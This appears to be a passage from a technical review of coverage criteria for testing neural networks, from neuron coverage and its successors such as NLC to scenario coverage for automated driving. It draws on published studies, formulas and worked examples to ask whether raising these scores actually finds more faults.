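It did this with only 221 to 864 new images per network, and DeepTest reported thousands of wrong steering decisions overall. To justify the metric, Tian and colleagues showed that coverage varies with the steering angle. The correlation was 0.78 for Epoch but only −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. All three correlations are statistically significant, but the two negative ones are very weak. They also relate coverage to the angle a network chose, not to whether that angle was wrong.

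### Adding a coverage term to two attacks

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested what happens to a test suite when someone deliberately raises its neuron coverage. The Java studies had sampled existing tests or used each project's suite as it was, whereas this team could vary how strongly they pushed for higher coverage.

They started from two standard ways of making adversarial examples. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes an image so as to make the network's error as large as possible, but no pixel may change by more than a fixed limit. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack has no fixed limit and looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. To each attack the researchers added a term that rewards more even neuron activity. With it, the CW attack minimises

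α·L(h(x + δ), y) + ‖δ‖ + λ·Σ D(out_l(x + δ), U).

Here x is the original image, δ the change to it and y the correct answer. The first term is small when the network h gives a wrong answer, and the second is the largest change to any pixel. The third, the coverage term, uses D to measure how far the outputs of a layer l are from a uniform pattern U, in which all of the layer's neurons are equally active. Minimising this difference makes inactive neurons more active and the most active ones less so. The researchers set λ, the weight of the coverage term, to 0 and to powers of ten from 1 to 100,000.

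The method usually increased coverage. At t = 0.2, the average increase was 17% of the original value. At t = 0.75, coverage fell by 16% for one of the steering networks, probably because the term also lowers the activation of neurons that were already very active.

The team used eight networks. Four recognised handwritten digits, two classified small colour photographs and two predicted steering angles. The team generated 2,095 suites of 100 images each and measured three properties of every suite.

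Defect detection was the share of the altered images that the network got wrong. For the steering networks, the researchers divided the range of angles into 25 intervals of 2 degrees and counted an answer in the wrong interval as an error.

The researchers measured naturalness with two scores for judging computer-generated pictures. The Inception Score is high when another network can clearly recognise what each picture shows and the pictures are varied. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the new pictures with the originals and is low when the two sets are similar. The researchers left out the digits because both scores assume natural pictures.

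The third property was how evenly the network's predictions spread over the possible answers. Every suite began with equal numbers of each class, so a network that answers "8" to nearly everything has a skewed output. The researchers used a measure of evenness from ecology,

evenness = −Σ p_c log p_c / log C,

where p_c is the share of predictions that fall in class c and C is the number of classes. It is 1 when all classes are equally common and 0 when the network always gives the same answer. If a digit network's predictions were half "3" and half "8", evenness would be log 2 / log 10, or 0.30.

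For each property, the study reports 64 correlations with neuron coverage. In the table, a correlation is strong if it is 0.7 or higher, the threshold Harel-Canada and colleagues use, and negative if higher coverage went with a worse result.

| Property | Strong positive | All negative | Strong negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 | 33 | 1 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 44 | 10 |
| Evenness of predictions | 3 | 21 | 2 |

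The evidence is clearest for naturalness. Between one pair of test suites, coverage rose from 29% to 33%, while the images' distance from the originals rose from 0.10 to 2.96 and they became visibly noisier.

For defect detection, the count of 33 negative correlations makes the harm look more consistent than it was, because it includes correlations as small as −0.04. Ten of the negative correlations were at least moderate (0.3 or more in size), but so were nine of the positive ones. The 64 results are also not independent, because they come from only 16 combinations of network and attack, with the same suites measured at four thresholds. Eight of the 64 are missing, probably because every suite in those groups had the same success rate. On these figures, neuron coverage was an unreliable and sometimes misleading guide to defect detection, but more coverage did not consistently mean fewer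 defects detected.

The evenness results are harder to interpret, because most of the correlations that weren't negative were positive, and evenness depends on whether the attacks succeed. If every attack fails, the network still classifies a balanced suite correctly and its predictions stay even, so a suite that finds no errors can score well on evenness.

The two strong positive correlations between coverage and defect detection, 0.76 and 0.75, both come from one digit-recognition network under the CW attack. For the same test suites, coverage correlated negatively with how evenly the network's predictions were spread across the digits (−0.70 and −0.76). Suites with higher coverage caused more misclassifications, but apparently by pushing many images towards the same few digits.

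### How raising coverage skews a test suite

Some kinds of image activate more neurons than others. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 100 images of each digit and ranked the digits by neuron coverage at ten thresholds. The digit 8 had the best average rank, 2.1, and the digit 6 the worst, 8.6. They then altered a set with 30 images of each digit to raise its coverage. Coverage at a threshold of 0.2 rose by about 40%, and the network classified 45% of the altered images as an 8. The search had added features of an 8 to many images because this was an easy way to activate more neurons. The model checker in the avionics study used a similar shortcut when it put a flight guidance unit into the required states through its link to the other unit.

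Neuron coverage also counts a neuron as covered once it has been active, even if it is never inactive, whereas branch coverage counts both outcomes of a decision. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible patterns of active and inactive neurons, or 64 for the six-neuron network, but the single pattern with every neuron active gives 100% coverage.

Harel-Canada and colleagues illustrate this with a driving network in which one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single picture of both covers both neurons. The test suite may then have no pictures of a stop sign on an empty road or of a car without a stop sign, and adding them would not raise the score.

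That example favours the metric because every neuron in it has one clear meaning. Studies that visualise what activates neurons have found many that respond to unrelated things, such as cats, foxes and cars. Neurons in a layer also jointly pass on information. Pei and colleagues had themselves noted that a neuron doesn't always correspond to one object or property.

This fits the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Among ordinary images, more active neurons can indicate more varied content, as the experiment with pairs of digits suggests. But the coverage term pushes towards equal activity throughout a layer. Ordinary images activated less than a quarter of the neurons on average at t = 0.2, so the term leads the search towards images unlike those for which the connection held.

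### How much of the harm comes from competition between two goals?

Some of the harm could come from the design of the experiment. A "defect" here is a successful adversarial example, and the attack and the coverage term both alter the same image. Under PGD they also share a fixed limit on how far each pixel can change. A change that activates an idle neuron may leave the attack too little room to fool the network.

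The success rates show this competition. The table gives the average share of images that fooled the network at each weight of the coverage term.

| Weight λ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

Almost any additional goal might have had a similar effect. For example, a term that rewarded greener images would also have diverted the attack from its original goal, but this wouldn't show that green images are bad tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues did not run a comparison with an unrelated term, so the fall from 65% to 35% can't be attributed to neuron coverage itself. The same objection applies to DeepXplore, which found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements with its coverage term.

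But competition cannot explain everything. For one of the photograph networks, the correlation between coverage at t = 0.2 and defect detection was 0.59 under one attack and 0.52 under the other, despite the competing term. Harel-Canada and colleagues also repeated their analysis on suites from DeepTest, which keeps images that raise coverage and has no built-in attack to compete with coverage. They again found no strong positive correlation with defect detection.

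That check has its own weakness, because many of the images from DeepTest and DeepXplore were driving scenes that had turned completely white but kept their original steering angles as the correct answers. Nobody could steer by such an image, so an answer that differs from the original angle isn't evidence of a fault.

Images that nobody has altered to fool a network offer better evidence. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reports that earlier studies had found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified images in a test set. So competition probably explains much of the fall in success rates, but even without it, coverage has no dependable positive link to misclassification.

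Almost all of these studies count failures rather than the faults that cause them. A hundred misclassified images might have a hundred causes or one, so a suite that finds fewer failures could reveal more faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* tries to address this by grouping similar mistakes and counting each group as one fault. Harel-Canada and colleagues did not group mistakes, so coverage may still help to find different kinds of mistake, as Pei and colleagues suggested. The skew towards the digit 8 makes this less likely, at least when coverage is the target.

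Harel-Canada and colleagues say they do not consider neuron coverage useless. They report a lack of correlation and warn against using coverage as the objective when generating tests. They recommend that test generators also aim for natural images and evenly distributed predictions. Scores for these qualities are also proxies, and a program could raise them in ways that do not improve testing. Yan and colleagues (2020) identified practical uses for existing neural network coverage metrics, but a later survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), still lists the relationship between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

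### Did coverage find the errors, or did the search?

DeepXplore and DeepTest found thousands of errors, but high neuron coverage may not be the reason. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019), a short paper with preliminary experiments, argues that the search for adversarial inputs is the more likely explanation. Adversarial examples turn up all over the space that coverage criteria divide into parts, so a tool that searches for them will succeed almost anywhere, whether or not it also tries to activate new neurons.

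DeepXplore's own figures support this, since the tool found more disagreements with the coverage term switched off. The evidence is not conclusive, because the comparison used only digits and did not count how many separate causes the disagreements had.

*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) explains why coverage should work better for ordinary programs than for neural networks. Testers assume that inputs which run the same part of a program behave alike, so one test can stand for many. They also assume that running every part will reveal rare errors. If one branch of a program mishandles every negative speed, a single negative test value reveals the fault, and further negative values add little. With a neural network, an image and an almost identical copy can activate nearly the same neurons while the network gets one right and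 the other wrong, so the result of one test is little evidence of how the network will handle similar inputs.

Misclassified ordinary images pose a different problem because they are spread thinly over the same space. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) summarises the argument that the criteria may be too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for these natural mistakes. Researchers have since proposed finer criteria, which may help with adversarial inputs but could make the problem with natural mistakes worse.

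Li and colleagues propose using neuron outputs instead to estimate how often a network will be wrong in the setting where people want to use it. Suppose a hospital wants to check a network it has bought on its own scans. It can easily collect thousands of scans, but establishing the correct diagnosis for one may require a biopsy. Their method uses the last hidden layer to pick a small set of scans whose neuron outputs are distributed like those of the whole collection. Doctors then label only that set, and the network's error rate on it is the estimate.

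In experiments with several image networks, the method needed about half as many labelled images as simple random sampling to reach the same precision. It uses neuron outputs to make the sample representative, so it gains nothing from activating as many neurons as possible. The estimate applies only to conditions like those in which the hospital collected its scans.

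## Later coverage criteria for neural networks

The idea behind neuron coverage may be sound, and the poor results may have come from a criterion that was too crude. It counts a neuron as covered once its output exceeds a threshold a single time, whatever else the neuron does. Researchers have since proposed stricter criteria, but when other researchers checked them, most were no better at telling good tests from bad ones. A more fundamental problem with these checks is that nobody has a list of a neural network's faults to check against.

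### Finer divisions of a neuron's output

In 2018 Lei Ma and colleagues introduced DeepGauge, a set of criteria based on how a network behaves on its training data. For each neuron, the tester records the lowest and highest outputs that the training images produce. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, give these definitions:

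- *k-multisection neuron coverage* divides each neuron's range into k equal sections. Coverage is the share of all these sections that at least one test reaches.
- *Neuron boundary coverage* looks outside the range. Each neuron has one region below its lowest training output and one above its highest, and coverage is the share of these regions that the tests reach.
- *Strong neuron activation coverage* counts only the upper regions.
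- *Top-k neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.
- *Top-k neuron patterns* counts the different combinations of most active neurons. It is a number, with no percentage.

Suppose a neuron's outputs range from 0 to 2 on the training images, and k is 4, so each section is 0.5 wide. Four test images produce outputs of 0.3, 0.4, 1.7 and 2.6. The first three fall in the first and last sections, so k-multisection coverage for this neuron is 50%. The output of 2.6 reaches the upper region but no output falls below 0, so boundary coverage is also 50%, and strong activation coverage is 100%. Ordinary neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 reached 100% with the third image. Only the k-multisection score gives the tester a reason to look for outputs between 0.5 and 1.5.

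A score that is harder to complete can still be easy to raise. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) measured how far different sets of images raised each score above the level that the training data had already reached. For one network, the 10,000 ordinary test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, added 8.5 percentage points to k-multisection coverage with k = 100. A second set, made by adding faint random noise to 10,000 copies of only 100 test images, added 27.0 points, about three times as much. For top-10 patterns, every image in both sets produced a new pattern, so the score reflected only the number of images.

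### Surprise and combinations of features

Surprise coverage, which Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo proposed in 2019, assumes that a good test input differs from the training data, but not too much. The tester gives each new input a surprise value by comparing its neuron outputs with those for the training inputs. The likelihood-based version estimates how probable the new outputs are given the training outputs, and the distance-based version measures how far they are from the training outputs. The tester then chooses a maximum value, divides the range up to it into equal buckets, and calculates the share of buckets that contain at least one test input.

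With a maximum of 10 and five buckets, tests with surprise values of 1, 1.5 and 7 fall into two buckets, so coverage is 40%. If the tester sets the maximum at 50, all three tests fall into the first bucket and coverage drops to 20%. The result depends heavily on a number that the tester picks, as it does with the threshold for neuron coverage.

Input-distribution coverage measures the variety of the test inputs, without using the tested network's internal activity. A separate network, a variational autoencoder, compresses each input into a short list of numbers that describe its features. The tester checks how many combinations of feature values appear in the test set. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that this score correlates strongly with fault detection and complements criteria based on neurons. This is one of the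 more favourable findings for any of these criteria, but they report it second-hand, citing the 2023 paper that introduced the criterion.

### Retraining on inputs that raise coverage

When a test exposes a fault in ordinary software, a programmer corrects the code, but developers of a neural network usually add the failing inputs to the training data and train the network again. If higher coverage makes tests better, one might expect retraining on inputs that raise coverage to produce a better network. Yan and colleagues tried this on eight networks and three collections of images. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with a larger network and a fourth collection, of satellite images.

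Yang and colleagues split the training images into parts. They used DeepHunter, a coverage-guided fuzzer for neural networks, to alter the images in one part at a time, for example by rotating or blurring them. They added an altered image to the training data only if the network misclassified it and it raised coverage. This gave them a series of training sets with growing coverage. They then retrained the original network on each set and measured its quality, mainly its robustness to adversarial examples. Like Yan and colleagues, they found that no measure of quality rose steadily with coverage.

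That is fairly weak evidence against coverage, because a useful trend can have dips. In a second, more direct experiment, Yang and colleagues compared networks retrained on altered images that raised coverage with networks retrained on altered images that did not. This time they retrained the network after each part of the training images, and both groups contained only images that its latest version misclassified. The networks retrained on the images that raised coverage were not significantly better on any of 11 measures of quality, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. Several of the p-values are identical, which tends to happen when a rank-based test has few data points, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Also, eight of the 11 measures describe the adversarial examples, such as how visible the changes are, and measure the network only indirectly.

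Yan and colleagues found that retraining networks on images from coverage-guided tools made them more robust against further images of the same kind, but not against PGD, the gradient-following attack that Harel-Canada and colleagues had used. Retraining on PGD examples protected against PGD but not against the coverage-guided tools. Yang and colleagues restricted one such tool, DeepHunter, to changing pixel values, as gradient attacks do, and found that retraining on gradient attacks still did not repair the failures it found. DeepHunter's ability to rotate and blur images therefore does not fully explain why this retraining fails.

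So the two kinds of tool seem to find different weaknesses, which is a reason to use both, even though gradient attacks fooled the networks significantly more often. It is less clear that the coverage-guided tools find weaknesses because they raise coverage. Any set of rotated and blurred images might have helped, and raising coverage made no detectable difference in the comparison between the two groups. Yan and colleagues also found that coverage-guided tools usually changed images more, and more visibly, than gradient attacks did. They liken this to giving a program inputs it was never meant to accept.

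Pavlitskaya and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, using a network that finds people in crowded scenes. Retraining on altered images made the network more robust, but they found no evidence that using coverage to choose the images helped.

Retraining is an indirect way to judge a test criterion, because an input can reveal a fault and still be poor training data. For instance, a single image may be too little to teach the network anything.

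### Coverage and diversity in ordinary test images

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* studies fault detection directly, using ordinary images and no attacks. The researchers tested six combinations of a network and an image collection. To estimate how many faults each network had, they used a clustering program to group similar misclassified images, and counted each group as one fault. They compared the images using 512 features from another network, VGG-16, along with the correct class and the wrong answer. The networks had between 85 and 187 faults by this count.

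To check the groups, the researchers retrained two of the networks separately for each network's ten largest groups, adding 85% of the group's images to the original training data. On average, the retrained networks got 67% and 69% of the group's remaining images right, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other groups. The images in a group therefore seem to share a cause, at least roughly.

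The researchers then drew 60 random sets of images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000, and checked whether sets with higher coverage contained more faults. This gave 30 correlations for each criterion. Between zero and five of the 30 were positive and statistically significant, depending on the criterion, and chance alone would produce about one.

A rival measure did much better. Geometric diversity treats each image as a vector of its VGG-16 features and calculates

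G = det(V Vᵀ),

where the rows of V are the vectors. G is the square of the volume that the vectors span. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, it equals 1 − cos²θ, which is 0 for identical images, 0.25 at 30 degrees and 1 at a right angle. The tester can calculate it without running the tested network. Geometric diversity correlated positively and significantly with the number of faults in all 30 cases, though the correlations were modest, typically around 0.3.

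This comparison may be biased towards diversity, because the features that define it also helped to define the faults. Images spread widely across these features are likely to fall into more groups. To test for a related problem on two of the networks, the researchers grouped all the test images, including those the network classified correctly, and found that sets covering more of these groups did not contain more faults. This weakens the objection, but diversity and the fault count still depend partly on the same features. In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated with the share of images misclassified. The case for diversity therefore depends on whether the misclassified images were grouped into faults correctly.

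No one in this study tried to maximise diversity either. Harel-Canada and colleagues found a problem with neuron coverage when they deliberately increased it, and an equivalent experiment on geometric diversity might or might not show the same problem.

### Neural Coverage

Yuan and colleagues argue that the earlier criteria wrongly divide continuous neuron outputs into arbitrary ranges and treat neurons as separate units, although the neurons in a layer work together. Their criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), measures how widely the outputs spread and how they vary together.

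The spread of one neuron is its variance, the average squared distance of its outputs from their mean. For two neurons, the covariance is the average product of their distances from their means. It is positive if the two outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. NLC adds up the absolute values of all variances and covariances in a layer, divides by the square of the number of neurons, and sums the results over the layers:

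NLC = Σ_l (1/m_l²) Σ_i Σ_j |cov(n_i, n_j)|,

where m_l is the number of neurons in layer l, and i and j run over those neurons. When i and j are the same neuron, the covariance is its variance. The tester has no threshold to choose, and the score has no maximum.

In the experiment with noisy copies, NLC ranked the sets in the order that Yuan and colleagues wanted. For the network described above, the 10,000 ordinary images raised NLC by 1.03, a set of 100,000 noisy copies raised it by 0.47, and the 10,000 noisy copies raised it by 0.05.

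NLC also worked well as a target for fuzzing. The fuzzer altered images for up to 10,000 rounds or six hours and kept an altered image only if it raised the chosen score. The table shows some results for one network on CIFAR-10.

| Score that guided the fuzzer | Images kept | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 10,000 | 4,730 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,817 | 1,063 |
| k-multisection coverage | 0 | 0 |
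| Neuron boundary coverage | 10 | 8 |
| Top-k patterns | 9,380 | 5,983 |
| NLC | 10,000 | 8,716 |

On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, changing images to raise NLC produced 9,975 misclassified images, compared with 6,448 from random changes. The errors with NLC were spread over more classes (732 compared with 595), and the images scored as more natural. They may have scored higher because the random changes did not have to pass the check that limited how much an image could change. Many of the misclassified images could also share a cause, so the counts do not show how many separate faults were found. Still, this is the best result here for a neural network criterion that a program actively tries to raise. Harel-Canada and colleagues did not find a similar benefit for neuron coverage.

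### A score that falls when testers add tests

Kim and colleagues accept the fuzzing experiment as properly designed. Their objection is that NLC is not a coverage criterion at all. (Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped to invent surprise coverage, one of the criteria that NLC was meant to improve on.)

Their main example needs only one neuron. Two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10. The mean is 0, so the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. A tester now adds two more tests, with outputs of +5 and −5. The variance becomes

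(100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5.

The larger suite contains every test in the smaller one, and the new tests might be the ones that expose a fault, yet its score is more than a third lower. Adding tests cannot lower statement coverage, because a line that one test has executed stays covered.

Yuan and colleagues knew that variance can fall, so they update the score only when a new input would raise it. As a result, the same four tests can get different scores in different orders. If +10 and −10 come first, the score reaches 100, and adding +5 and −5 doesn't change it. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5.

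To measure this effect in practice, Kim and colleagues fed test sets to three networks in 20 random orders each. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest. On ImageNet, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. These differences are much smaller than in the example, but a team could still raise its score by several percent by shuffling its tests.

They also object to adding everything up. In the networks they examined, the last layer contributed over 89% of the total, so NLC says little about the others. Within a layer, the sum hides which neurons vary together. Kim and colleagues give these two covariance tables for three neurons:

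| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, neuron 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Case A, neuron 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Case A, neuron 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Case B, neuron 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Case B, neuron 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Case B, neuron 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

In case A, neuron 2 varies with both neighbours. In case B, neurons 1 and 3 vary together and neuron 2 is independent. The entries add up to 16 in both cases, so NLC is 16/9 for each. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant instead, which is 56 for case A and 48 for case B. They concede that it takes longer to compute and would not stop the score from falling when testers add tests. Geometric diversity, which is also a determinant, can fall in the same way. Adding an exact duplicate of an image reduces it to zero, so testers have to remove duplicates first.

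Yuan and colleagues set no maximum for NLC because, in their view, 100% neuron coverage wrongly suggests that the tests have explored everything and gives a fuzzer no further guidance. They advise developers to raise NLC as far as they can, and suggest that when the score stops rising, the tests have explored nearly all of the network's behaviour.

Whether this answer is good enough depends on how the score is used. A fuzzer needs only a signal for choosing which inputs to keep, and Kim and colleagues agree that NLC could be useful for that or for comparing test sets, except that adding tests can lower the score. A score without a maximum is little help to someone deciding whether a network has been tested enough. A score that has levelled off is not much help either, since fuzzers for ordinary programs kept finding bugs after coverage had nearly stopped rising. Advice to push the score as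 high as possible also creates the pressure that Goodhart's law describes. Extreme outputs raise the variance, so the highest-scoring suite in the example has no moderate tests.

### No agreed list of faults

The Java studies could test a criterion against mutants or against bugs that developers had found and fixed. When a neural network mistakes a cat for a dog, there is no faulty line of code to serve as the bug. Researchers must therefore choose what to compare a criterion against, and that choice can determine whether the criterion appears to work.

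The next table compares two choices of images. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a good criterion should score adversarial examples above ordinary test images, and checked this on three networks with two attacks each. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* used groups of misclassified ordinary images.

| Criterion | Adversarial images scored higher (of 6 comparisons) | Significant positive correlation with fault groups (of 30) |
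|---|---|---|
| Neuron boundary coverage | 6 | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 6 | 2 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 6 | 0 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 3 | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 0 | 2 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 0 | 4 |
| k-multisection coverage | 0 | 5 |
| NLC | 6 | not tested |
| Geometric diversity | not tested | 30 |

The studies used different networks and settings, and the numbers in the last column are mostly too small to rank the criteria. But the criteria that look perfect on adversarial images do no better than the rest on ordinary mistakes. This is probably because adversarial changes push neuron outputs outside the range seen in training, and boundary coverage and strong activation coverage count such outputs. Yuan and colleagues, who suspected this, added adversarial changes to 1,000 test images without altering the network's answers. In several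 cases these images had higher coverage than the full set of 10,000.

Kim and colleagues question this assumption. In ordinary software, one test that exposes a fault usually has lower coverage than a broad suite that exposes none. A set of only adversarial examples is similarly narrow, so there is no reason to expect it to score highly. They also doubt that noisy copies of 100 images must be less diverse than 10,000 different images. In the neuron activity they produced, copies of 100 randomly chosen images were close to the full test set, while copies of 100 similar images were much further from it. This shows that a set of images can produce diverse neuron activity without looking diverse to a person. The finding offers little reassurance to a tester who wants to know whether the suite includes enough different kinds of picture.

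Kim and colleagues also tested the harmless adversarial changes using mutants, which are copies of a network trained with a deliberate mistake, such as a badly chosen training setting. The ordinary test images detected 44 of 101 mutants and the altered images detected 46, so the altered images were not weaker tests, contrary to what Yuan and colleagues had assumed. This counterexample is weak because the difference is only two mutants, and because Kim and colleagues describe altering the whole test set, whereas Yuan and colleagues altered only a tenth of it.

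For future studies, Kim and colleagues propose comparing a series of test sets, each containing the one before it. Each set is then at least as strong as the last, and researchers can measure how clearly a criterion responds to the added tests. Kim and colleagues also recommend judging criteria by whether they help to find many kinds of fault, including mistakes developers make when building and training networks. Mutants can imitate some of these mistakes, but researchers still lack a comprehensive collection of real neural network faults, comparable to Defects4J for Java, to check how good the imitation is.

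## Scenario coverage in automated driving

Neuron coverage measures what happens inside a network, whereas scenario coverage counts the traffic situations that a complete automated vehicle has faced in testing. Engineers can measure scenario coverage without the network or its training data, and Neelofar and Aleti (2023) point out in *Towards Reliable AI* that testers of whole systems often have neither. The score depends heavily on how traffic is divided into situations to count.

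### Domains, scenarios and situations

Developers design an automated driving system for particular conditions, which they list in its operational design domain (ODD). An ODD might include motorways with marked lanes, in daylight, in dry weather or light rain, at up to 130 km/h. A snowy village street would be outside this ODD.

A scenario describes what happens around a vehicle over a short period. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) distinguishes scenarios from scenario categories. "Cut-in" is a category that includes every case in which another vehicle changes lane and ends up directly in front. A particular cut-in, with specific values for parameters such as speed and gap, is a scenario. Because these parameters are continuous, a single category contains a practically unlimited number of scenarios.

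Some researchers count situations instead of scenarios. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) defines a situation as a starting state and rules for what can follow. One example is a road map with parked cars and other drivers who may turn at junctions. A scripted scenario fixes the sequence of events, whereas in a situation the sequence also depends on what the tested vehicle does. Testers can score coverage of both in much the same way.

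### How testers score coverage

One method uses labels. Engineers attach tags such as "truck" or "vehicle alongside on the left" to each recorded scenario. The tag coverage that de Gelder and colleagues propose is

tag coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories),

where the sum runs over every tag L and category C, N(L, C) is the number of recorded scenarios in category C with tag L, and n is the number of examples the engineers want of each combination. Suppose they want ten examples each of cut-ins and overtakings by cars and by trucks. They have 40 cut-ins by cars but only 3 by trucks, and 25 and 10 overtakings. Coverage is (10 + 3 + 10 + 10)/40, or 82.5%. Each combination counts for at most ten, so the surplus of cars can't make up for the missing trucks.

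Tag coverage measures how much of the ODD appears in the data. To check whether the scenario categories describe everything in the data, de Gelder and colleagues use time coverage, the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario, and actor coverage, the share of relevant road users who take part in at least one.

Other coverage scores divide each parameter's range into bins. A cut-in, for example, might have three parameters: the tested vehicle's speed (80 to 130 km/h), the gap (0 to 50 m), and how much slower the other vehicle is travelling (0 to 25 km/h). Splitting each range into five equal bins gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 cells, and cell coverage is the share of cells with at least one test. Testers can also count single bins, or pairs of bins from two different parameters, which are much easier to cover fully.

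| Items counted | Number of items | Fewest tests for 100% | Share of cells those tests hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bins | 15 | 5 | 4% |
| Pairs of bins | 75 | 25 | 20% |
| Cells | 125 | 125 | 100% |

*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) reports that coverage arguments mostly consider factors one at a time or in combinations of two or three. A real operational design domain (ODD) has many more than three parameters, so a test suite with 100% pair coverage may include only a tiny share of the possible combinations of all parameters.

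Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, measure volume instead. The volume V of the scenario space is the product of the parameter ranges, multiplied by the number of options for any parameter with separate values, such as road type. They assume that each test accounts for a small box around it, which extends a distance wᵢ on either side of the tested value of parameter i. Full coverage then takes

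n = V / Π(2wᵢ)

tests, rounded up. Coverage is the share of the volume inside the boxes of tests that the vehicle passed, so unlike the other scores it also depends on how well the vehicle did.

In the cut-in example, V is 50 × 50 × 25 = 62,500. If a test accounts for 5 km/h, 5 m and 2.5 km/h on either side, its box has a volume of 10 × 10 × 5 = 500, and full coverage takes 125 tests. If the engineers halve those margins, full coverage takes 1,000 tests, and the original 125 cover only 12.5% of the space, even though the vehicle and its test results are the same.

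### Scenarios from German motorways

De Gelder and colleagues tried their scores on HighD, a set of drone footage from six sites on German motorways that covers more than 40,000 km of driving. They treated each of 109,986 vehicles in turn as the vehicle of interest, and a program extracted about 237,000 scenarios in ten categories. The vehicles were ordinary traffic and none were automated, so the scores describe the material from which engineers can build tests.

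The researchers used 18 tags, which gave 180 combinations of tag and category. Every combination occurred at least 12 times, so tag coverage was 100% when they required ten examples of each, but it fell below 100% when they required 100.

Time coverage was about 75%. The rest of the time, there was either no other vehicle or none doing anything that matched the ten categories. Adding an eleventh category, "no vehicle ahead", would have raised the score to 100% without any new data.

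Actor coverage had a more informative gap, reaching 100% only for vehicles in the same lane and at most 10 m ahead. Vehicles two lanes away had no main role in any category, so a team that considers them relevant would know it needs more categories.

### The case for scenario coverage

Scenario coverage is an alternative to counting kilometres. Distance has no maximum, so no number of kilometres means that testing is complete. Zhao and colleagues note that repeated trips on quiet motorways add little information. Random routes can also miss whole types of road. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ten built-in maps of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, contain only two roundabouts. Unlike a mileage total, a coverage report would show the lack of roundabout tests.

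Hawkins and Alexander also argue that listing traffic situations can help reveal missing code. For example, a vehicle's software may have no logic for overtaking an unusually wide vehicle. Code coverage can't reveal this omission, and neither can tests based on requirements if nobody wrote the requirement. A list of traffic situations might still include wide vehicles. Listing situations is a different task from designing the software, so the people who do it are less likely to repeat the developers' wrong assumptions. This is an advantage over statement coverage, although it still depends on someone thinking of wide vehicles.

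Testers can use coverage to track which situations they have tested and use separate metrics to judge how the vehicle drove in them. Mühlenstädt and Bause mention an industrial approach that uses coverage buckets alongside performance metrics such as time to collision, which is how soon two vehicles would crash if neither changed course or speed. De Gelder and colleagues likewise offer their coverage scores as one part of a safety argument and say that 100% coverage is not always practical or necessary.

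### Full coverage can miss a small region of failures

Suppose the vehicle in the cut-in example brakes too late only within a 2 km/h band of speeds, a 2 m band of gaps and half of one speed-difference bin. These failures fill 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2% of a single cell. If a tester runs one test at a random point in each of the 125 cells, coverage is 100%, but the one test in the cell with the failures has a 98% chance of missing them.

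With k random tests in that cell, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98ᵏ, which first exceeds 95% at k = 149. The tester doesn't know which cell to search, so every cell needs 149 tests, for a total of 149 × 125 = 18,625. Cell coverage reaches 100% after the first 125 tests, one in each cell, and the other 18,500 don't raise it.

A search that moves towards near misses could find the region sooner than random testing. The tester would then rely on how close the vehicle came to a crash, which cell coverage does not record.

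### Raising the score by changing the bins

A team can also raise its coverage without running any more tests. Suppose it divides speed into ten bins and its tests hit the first, third, fifth, seventh, ninth and tenth, so coverage is 60%. If the team merges neighbouring bins in pairs, each of the five new bins contains at least one test, and coverage rises to 100%.

Widening the bins to make scenario coverage easier to reach is causal Goodhart, like splitting decisions to make MC/DC easier to satisfy. It can happen without any intent to cheat, because every bin needs some width and engineers have good reasons to prefer a manageable number of bins. If a team fixes and publishes its bins before testing, others can at least see any later changes.

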